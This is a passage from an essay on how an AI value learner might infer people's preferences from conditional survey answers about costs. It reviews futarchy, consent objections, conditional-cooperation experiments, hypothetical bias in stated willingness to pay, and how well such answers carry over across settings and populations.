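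Whoever picks the estimate after seeing the schedule may be tempted to pick the one that leads to the result they want. A rule for choosing the estimate, published before anyone sees the answers, would make that harder to do. It would also make it easier to promise respondents that they can't influence the estimate.

Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, proposes a more radical separation called futarchy, in which voters would say what they want and speculators would bet on how to get it. Elected representatives would oversee a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if market prices indicated that it would raise that measure. Hanson argues that speculative markets pool information very well, while democracies often fail to.

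The same principle could apply to the safety measure on a smaller scale. Respondents would say at which costs they want it, and traders would bet on what it will cost. A contract might pay $1 for every dollar the installation costs, with all trades cancelled if the measure is never installed. A price of $60 would then suggest an expected cost of about $60. Other contracts could each pay out if the cost falls within a certain range. Their prices would indicate the chance of each range, which the learner needs for decisions that can't wait.

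This is easier than Hanson's version in one respect, because people can agree on an installer's bill more readily than on a measure of national welfare. Traders also lose money if they let their politics influence their forecasts, whereas commentators may not. But few people would bet on one household's installation, so the method suits large programmes better.

Cancelled trades can also distort the price. Suppose the bill is equally likely to be $20 or $100, and everyone knows that an inspection will reveal it before the learner decides. If the person's limit is $50, the installation will go ahead only if the bill is $20. Trades are cancelled if the bill would be $100, so the contract sells for $20 even though the expected cost is $60. A learner that took the price as its estimate and skipped the inspection would go ahead even if the bill were $100.

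### Can beliefs and values be separated this cleanly?

One objection is that people's beliefs about cost partly express their values. The French opponents of a carbon tax who discarded favourable information about it may have disliked the tax before they considered what it would cost them. If so, a value learner that replaces their estimate with an expert's is treating a political objection as an arithmetical mistake.

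Conditional questions answer much of this objection because they let opponents reject the tax at every stated cost. If someone who dislikes the tax for other reasons refuses it even at $1, the learner has no grounds to attribute their opposition to a false belief. Someone who accepts the tax at $20 but insists that the real figure is $100 has told the learner that cost matters to them.

The objection applies to experts as well. Advocates of a policy have reasons to favor low estimates of its cost, and even an impartial economist has to decide what counts as a cost. The estimate for a carbon fee depends on whether the economist subtracts money the government returns to households, or includes jobs lost in coal towns. A betting market can't settle these questions, because someone has to define the cost before anyone can bet on it. The learner should therefore use the definition respondents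 saw. AP-NORC asked about the increase in a household's monthly energy bills, so the answers don't show what people would accept if the cost also included lost jobs.

Somebody also chooses the survey's range of costs in advance, and that choice can change both the answers and the averages calculated from them. A committee that agreed on a neutral way to choose the final estimate could still have influenced the decision months earlier by approving the questionnaire. Including every estimate in the dispute, with some margin on either side, would reduce this influence.

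The hardest objection is that the person may not have consented to the purchase. Suppose they believe the safety measure costs $100 but would want it at $20, and the learner, confident that it costs $20, buys it. The person, who will pay the difference if the learner is wrong, could fairly protest that they agreed to buy it only if it actually cost $20, not if an AI system thought it did.

On the other hand, if a learner never acted on estimates people reject, any false belief about cost could stop it from using a correct estimate. If the bill really is $20 and the person values the measure at $50, turning it down because they overestimate the bill costs them $30. The problem is unavoidable for public policies, because some people will reject the official figure on almost any question.

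The learner can separately ask people who should decide which cost applies. Some would accept an independent auditor's figure, others would want to see the bill themselves, and a few might trust the learner. If someone can guarantee the price, the dispute no longer matters to the person paying. An installer who promises to charge no more than $20 guarantees that the condition holds, and a sceptic who is wrong about the cost loses nothing. A legislature could similarly write a carbon fee that lapses if the average household's bills rise by more than $20 a month. Some households would still pay more than that, so only a limit on the increase in each household's bill would fully respect people's answers.

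## Do the answers predict choices in other settings?

A household that said yes at $20 in a survey may still turn the installer away, even if the price is guaranteed to be $20. A value learner might use the household's answers to predict its choice at a cost the survey didn't include, its choice a year later, or its choice about a similar measure. It might also predict what the household will do when it has to pay, or what people who never took the survey would want. Any of these predictions could fail even if the others are correct.

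### Looking up an answer later

The closest test of this kind of lookup comes from the cooperation game, where players fill in a table of what they would give for each average contribution by the others. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students in Zurich fill in the table and also play ten ordinary rounds, with groups reshuffled each round. In every round, players chose a contribution and estimated the others' average, with a small payment for accuracy. Half the sessions started with the table and half with the rounds.

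The researchers then used the tables much as a value learner would use a choice schedule. If a player expected the others to give 10 tokens, the researchers looked up the row for 10 in that player's table and treated the entry as a prediction. They measured how closely people followed these predictions with a regression:

contribution = a + p × predicted contribution + q × belief

If the tables predicted choices perfectly, p would be 1 and q would be 0, because a player's belief would affect the choice only by determining which row applies.

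| Players and rounds | Weight on the prediction (p) | Separate weight on the belief (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all ten rounds | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Without the 10% whose tables fitted no recognised type, all rounds | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| The same players, rounds 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| The same players, rounds 6 to 10 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Suppose a player's table lists a contribution of 4 tokens when the others give 10, and the player expects them to give 10. The regression predicts a contribution of about 7 tokens with the weights in the second row and about 6 with the weights for the last five rounds.

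In the last three rows, p and q add up to roughly 1, so Fischbacher and Gächter describe what people gave as a weighted average of the table entry and the amount they expected from others. Most people committed in their tables to giving somewhat less than the others, so this average is higher than the table entry, and people gave more in the rounds than their tables implied. The researchers suggest that some players may have given extra to encourage cooperation among the participants as a whole, even though the groups kept changing. That would also explain why the tables predicted giving better in later rounds, when players had less future cooperation to gain.

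Part of the shortfall in p may be statistical. Careless entries in the tables push p towards zero and, because the predictions are correlated with the beliefs, push q up. Consistent with this explanation, p rises from 0.24 to 0.44 when the unclassifiable players are excluded. People who have decided to give a lot may also persuade themselves that others will do the same, in which case the decision influences the reported belief rather than the reverse.

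The tables predicted the group's average contributions better than individual contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds using each participant's table, the weights for the full sample and a rule for how people revised their beliefs. Average contributions in the simulation fell almost exactly as they had in the experiment, although this wasn't an independent forecast, because the weights came from the same data. For individuals, the correlation between simulated and actual contributions was only 0.46. When the researchers dropped the extra weight on beliefs and assumed that players expected the previous round's average, simulated contributions fell much faster than real ones.

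In *Conditional cooperation*, Burlando and Guala had 92 people in Trento fill in a similar table and then play 20 rounds. Eight people wrote zero in every row but gave an average of almost 5 tokens out of 20. Those who wrote larger amounts when others contributed more gave about 10.5, half a token more than their groups' average, although they had written that they would give less than others did. The two who had promised everything in every row gave 15.5.

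The tables therefore put these types of people in the right order but got the amounts wrong. Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012), in *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, compared the same people's tables with their ordinary decisions and reached a similar conclusion about the order. A learner can trust such answers more for identifying which households care most about a measure than for predicting whether a particular household will pay $60.

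### When the rules or the wording change

In their experiments, Gächter and Marino Fages used groups of 3, 9 and 30 and varied how much each token in the fund paid every member, from 0.04 to 0.8 tokens. Participants filled in a table for their version, then made one ordinary decision in the same version.

People's tables were much alike across versions, but their beliefs about what others would give differed. In groups of three, raising the payment per token from 0.4 to 0.8 increased the amount people expected others to give by 0.6 tokens out of 10, and the amount they themselves gave by 1.0. The higher payment had little effect of its own once the researchers had accounted for each person's table and belief, so people gave more mainly because they expected others to give more.

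The weight on the table's prediction ranged from 0.56 to 0.78 across the two studies and two ways of paying for the tables, well above the 0.24 in Zurich. This is encouraging, but the task was easier because participants made a single decision a few minutes after completing the table, in exactly the game it described. Nobody filled in a table for one version and then played another, so although the results show that a population's answers are similar across versions, they don't show that an individual's answers carry over.

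Wording can also change the tables. In one version of the game, players start with tokens and decide how many to put into the fund. In another, the tokens start in the fund and players decide how many to take out. Gächter and Marino Fages cite experiments by Gächter, Kölle and Quercia in which fewer people matched others' cooperation, and more people gave nothing, when the tokens started in the fund. Isler and colleagues later replicated this result. Similarly, people might answer differently depending on whether a survey described $60 as the price of a safety measure or as a refund for going without it. A learner should use the description people will see when they make the real decision.

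A more basic objection is that the tables may reflect confusion. A selfish player who wrongly thinks that matching others earns the most money will fill in a rising table and look like a cooperative person. This is the original problem again, except that the false belief is about the rules instead of the cost. Fischbacher and Gächter tried to prevent it by waiting until every participant had correctly answered ten questions about the game. Gächter and Marino Fages also cite later work in which the mix of types was mostly the same whether or not people understood the incentives. That is a good reply to the claim that confusion explains the overall pattern, but it doesn't show that any particular person's table is free of mistakes. The results for the unclassifiable players in Zurich suggest that some people's tables contain many.

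These experiments are an imperfect guide to questions about cost. The rows describe other people's generosity, which players may feel obliged to return, whereas a $60 bill creates no such obligation. The separate weight on beliefs may therefore be specific to cooperation. The tables also mostly measure how people respond to each other, and their stability is weak evidence about how people respond to prices. When the payment per token rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the net cost of giving a token fell from 0.6 to 0.2, yet people's tables hardly changed. A household's answers about a safety measure should change a great deal if the measure's price falls by two thirds.

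### When the money is real

In the cooperation games, a player could lose real money on any row of the table. In most surveys about stated costs, respondents risk no money, and people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, a gap economists call hypothetical bias.

Estimates of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay, vary widely. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reports that meta-analyses put stated willingness to pay at between 1.2 and 3.13 times the real amount. The lowest figure comes from *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019), which pooled 77 studies, and the highest dates from 2004. A few extreme results can distort an average ratio. In the 28 studies covered by *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference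 Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues), the median ratio was only 1.35, but some ratios were far higher.

For some decisions, the prediction is the same across the range of ratios. Suppose a household says that it would pay up to $70 for the safety measure. Dividing by 1.2 gives a real limit of about $58, by 1.35 about $52, and by 3.13 about $22. In all three cases, the household would accept a $20 bill and refuse a $60 bill, although it said yes to both in the survey. But these ratios are averages, and some people would pay the full amount they state.

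Haghani and colleagues also reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices among options with choices in more realistic conditions. Studies of health care often found negligible bias, studies of shopping and transport usually found considerable bias, and studies of the environment had mixed results. In many of the 57 articles, people overstated how much they would pay in total, or how often they would buy anything at all, while their trade-offs between features were about right. A survey might therefore exaggerate how many households would buy a safety measure but correctly estimate that they would pay $15 extra to have it installed a day sooner. Whitehead and others found this pattern in a study of beach visits, where hypothetical answers reliably estimated how sensitive visitors were to cost, but not how many trips they would take.

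The bias also depends on whether paying seems virtuous. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter compared hypothetical and real choices, and found significant bias for supporting a wildlife campaign but none for an ordinary voucher. Taylor and others found a similar contrast between planting trees in public places and a private good. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter argue that people like to think of themselves as generous, which costs nothing when the money is imaginary. By this reasoning, a survey would exaggerate support more for a device that protects the neighbours than for one that protects only the buyer.

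They add that real payments in an experiment may also be too high, because participants are invited to contribute to a good cause. A learner that adjusts survey answers to match laboratory donations could therefore still overestimate what people would give in everyday life.

In an earlier study, Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found less bias when the same people made both the hypothetical and the real choices than when different people made each. They think people try to be consistent with what they said before. An experiment that asks the same person twice may therefore make surveys look more accurate than they are, since people who get a bill two years later may not remember what they told the interviewer.

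### Donations, taxes and binding votes

Much of the evidence about public policies comes from donations. According to Haghani and colleagues, researchers testing environmental surveys have almost always used a donation as the real choice, usually from money that participants received in the laboratory. A vote on a compulsory tax differs from a donation because everyone pays if the tax passes. Svenningsen and Jacobsen found that stated willingness to pay for climate policies was much the same for a tax as for a donation, but both payments were hypothetical, so this doesn't show that real votes and real donations would match.

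Every vote in the Tennessee tree-planting experiment was binding, so we can't tell how much hypothetical votes would have differed. Vossler and others compared real and hypothetical choices about public goods in field experiments, and concluded that people can answer hypothetical questions truthfully if they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Even truthful answers may predict national votes poorly, because months of campaigning may change what people believe and want.

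In a meta-analysis of 131 studies, *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) linked smaller hypothetical bias to questions that offer several options, surveys that respondents expect to have consequences, and follow-up questions about how certain respondents are. They also found that "cheap talk", a short script warning respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, helps reduce the bias.

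Individual tests provide weaker support for cheap talk. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined twelve studies that had tested a script and published its wording. Only three found it clearly effective, and four had mixed results. Earlier research suggests that the script's warning works best when people know little about the product. The warning may simply make people more cautious, which would lower accurate answers as well as exaggerated ones.

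### Correcting the answers with real choices

Another approach is to use some real choices to learn how hypothetical answers are biased. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, tried this with 365 people at a Stanford laboratory and 189 snacks. One group decided whether to buy each snack at 25 cents and at 75 cents, knowing that the researchers would draw one decision at random and carry it out. These participants were hungry and could eat nothing else during the half-hour wait that followed. Other groups answered the same questions hypothetically.

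| | Would buy at 25 cents | Would buy at 75 cents | Effect of the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real choices | 28% | 20% | −7.5 points |
| Hypothetical choices | About 39% | About 23% | −15.9 points |

(The researchers report that people said yes to 31% of the hypothetical offers on average, and the two shares follow from this and the price effect.)

People overstated their purchases by about 11 points at 25 cents but only 3 at 75 cents, so they appeared twice as sensitive to the price as they were. No single ratio can correct the answers at both prices, because hypothetical purchases were about 1.4 times real purchases at 25 cents and 1.15 times at 75 cents. In the earlier model, a learner that took the answers literally would overestimate w, the weight people give to each dollar. A cheap-talk script made the problem worse, increasing the apparent effect of the higher price to 18.8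 points.

Bernheim and colleagues then imagined that shops had sold each snack at only one of the two prices, and kept only the real choices at that price. They fitted a line relating the real share of buyers for each snack to the hypothetical share. An extra 10 points in the hypothetical share corresponded to about 5 points in the real share, and the relationship was much the same at both prices. The line predicts that a 15.9-point fall in the hypothetical share would come with a fall of about 8 points in the real share, close to the actual 7.5.

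The method can also predict the effect of a price at which nobody has bought anything. With real choices only at 75 cents, different versions of the method predicted falls of 7.7 to 9.3 points. With real choices only at 25 cents, the predictions ranged from 7.3 to 14.7. The least accurate version relied on the amounts people said they would pay. For nearly every snack, at least half of the respondents were willing to pay 25 cents, so the data contained almost no unpopular offers, and the researchers had to extend the line beyond the data.

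A learner could similarly offer the safety measure at a real price in a few towns and use the results to correct survey answers elsewhere. The real offers should include some that most people refuse, because otherwise the learner would have to guess what happens at the costs where people start to say no. It would also need to check that the bias is the same at each cost, although Bernheim and colleagues have since revised the method to allow for some differences.

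The correction applies to populations, not individuals. Different people made the real and hypothetical choices, so the experiment can't show whether someone who said yes to a snack would have bought it. At the product level, the hypothetical answers predicted which snacks were popular better than they predicted which snacks' sales depended most on price. The correlation between hypothetical and real purchases across snacks and prices was 0.75, but it was only 0.44 between the hypothetical and real effects of the price rise.

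### Larger decisions

Hypothetical answers also seem to exaggerate the effect of money on retirement. Koşar and O'Dea describe a survey by Van Soest and Vonkova, who asked people to choose among retirement plans with different ages and incomes. Financial incentives often had a larger effect on these choices than researchers had estimated from real retirements. Van Soest and Vonkova attribute the difference to the more flexible options in their survey, which is reasonable, since many workers can't retire gradually even if they want to. But part of the gap may be hypothetical bias, because people in the snack experiment overreacted to stated prices even when the options were identical.

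In another case, survey answers agreed with the response to a real policy. Researchers had offered randomly chosen landless households in Bangladesh a single payment to help a member move away for work. Lagakos and others built a model from the households' responses, and the model implied that moving has large non-monetary drawbacks. The same households' answers to hypothetical choices about migration supported this conclusion. This is better evidence than agreement between two surveys, but it confirms only that these drawbacks matter in general, not the exact payment at which a given household would move.

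Delavande and Zafar asked Pakistani students to rank universities at actual prices, and used the answers to model the students' preferences. The model accurately predicted how the students ranked the same universities when asked to suppose that money was no obstacle. Both rankings were survey answers, however, so the result shows that the students were consistent, but it doesn't show whether they would have enrolled where they said.

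Sometimes researchers have no real choices to compare with people's answers. Krueger and Kuziemko used hypothetical questions to estimate how the price of health insurance affects demand among uninsured people. A learner asking about a new safety measure would have the same problem. It could test its method on similar products that people can already buy, but it would have to assume that the bias carries over to the new measure.

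### The same people at a later date

People's tables in the cooperation game seem fairly stable, though the evidence is again about groups. Gächter and Marino Fages cite two studies in which the mix of types stayed similar over time. In Zurich, people who had played ten rounds, and so had some experience of how others behave, filled in the table in much the same way as people who hadn't yet played.

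The most direct figure for individual answers about prices comes from the digital-twin research, in which people gave the same answer about buying a product at a stated price 85% of the time in a second survey round. If nobody's preferences had changed and all the differences were random slips, an error rate of about 8% in each round would produce that level of agreement. If some people had really changed their minds, the error rate would be lower. In either case, a learner should expect most of the changed answers at costs close to a person's limit. If a person had switched between $40 and $60, asking again at those two prices would therefore be more useful than asking again at $20 and $100.

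Poll totals don't show how stable individual people's preferences are. When support for a carbon fee falls by five points, 5% of people may have turned against it, or 20% may have turned against it while 15% moved the other way. The difference hardly matters to a government that follows the majority, but a learner that uses old answers to predict what each person wants would be wrong about 5 people in a hundred in the first case and 35 in the second.

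Answers can also be consistent but wrong. Koşar and O'Dea discuss research by Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner on an American college where many more students intended to study science than eventually did. An important reason was that students had overestimated their ability in science. If the researchers had repeated the question a week after the students arrived, the answers would probably have been stable, because nobody had yet seen a grade. A question such as "Would you still study science if your grades were below average?" might have predicted more of the later choices.

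A later choice can differ from an earlier answer without making that answer wrong. A person who loses their job may refuse a $40 bill that they had honestly accepted a year earlier, because each dollar now matters more to them. Someone who gave a 30% chance of paying $60 may later pay it without contradicting that estimate. Researchers can check such estimates only by following many people who gave the same figure and counting how many pay. In the earlier model, time can change b, w or the unstated details in e, and a single new answer doesn't show which changed.

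### Other populations

The cooperation tables give some idea of how much answers differ from place to place:

| Sample | Gave more when others gave more | Wrote zero in every row |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, 44 people | 50% | 30% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter, 140 students in Zurich | 55% | 23% |
| Burlando and Guala, 92 people in Trento | 76% | 9% |
| Gächter and Marino Fages, 936 people aged 18 to 25 in the UK | 81% | 5% |

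Someone who used the Zurich results to predict behaviour in Trento would have expected more than twice as many people to write zero throughout as actually did. Burlando and Guala point to earlier evidence that Italians cooperate more than people in English-speaking countries, but the British sample had the highest share of people who matched others' cooperation. The studies also differed in their payoffs, in how participants took part and partly in how the researchers classified the tables, so nationality may have little to do with the differences in results. Most participants were students or young adults, so the table provides no evidence about pensioners.

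Hypothetical bias can differ between groups too. In Brown and Taylor's study of a public good, men overstated their willingness to pay by three times as much as women did. A learner that corrected everyone's answers by the average amount would overestimate what men would pay and underestimate what women would. A correction from one population could also be wrong for another with a different mix of people, even if each person's values were the same in both places.

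Answers from one group can still help to predict what another will do. Bernheim and colleagues studied whether loans on a website for small-sum lending attract money faster when a sponsor promises to match what lenders put in. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, rather than the lenders, to judge borrowers' profiles with and without a matching offer, then used real lending data to correct the answers. The corrected estimate was close to the result of a randomised experiment on the website.

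The result in that case depended heavily on the lending data, which showed how the workers' judgements related to what lenders did. Bernheim and colleagues expect their method to be more accurate when respondents resemble the people making the real decisions and can easily picture those decisions. Before using a schedule from one city in another, a learner could ask a few hundred people in the second city about two or three of the same costs. If 60% accept the $40 cost in the first city and 40% accept it in the second, the learner needs a new schedule for the second city.
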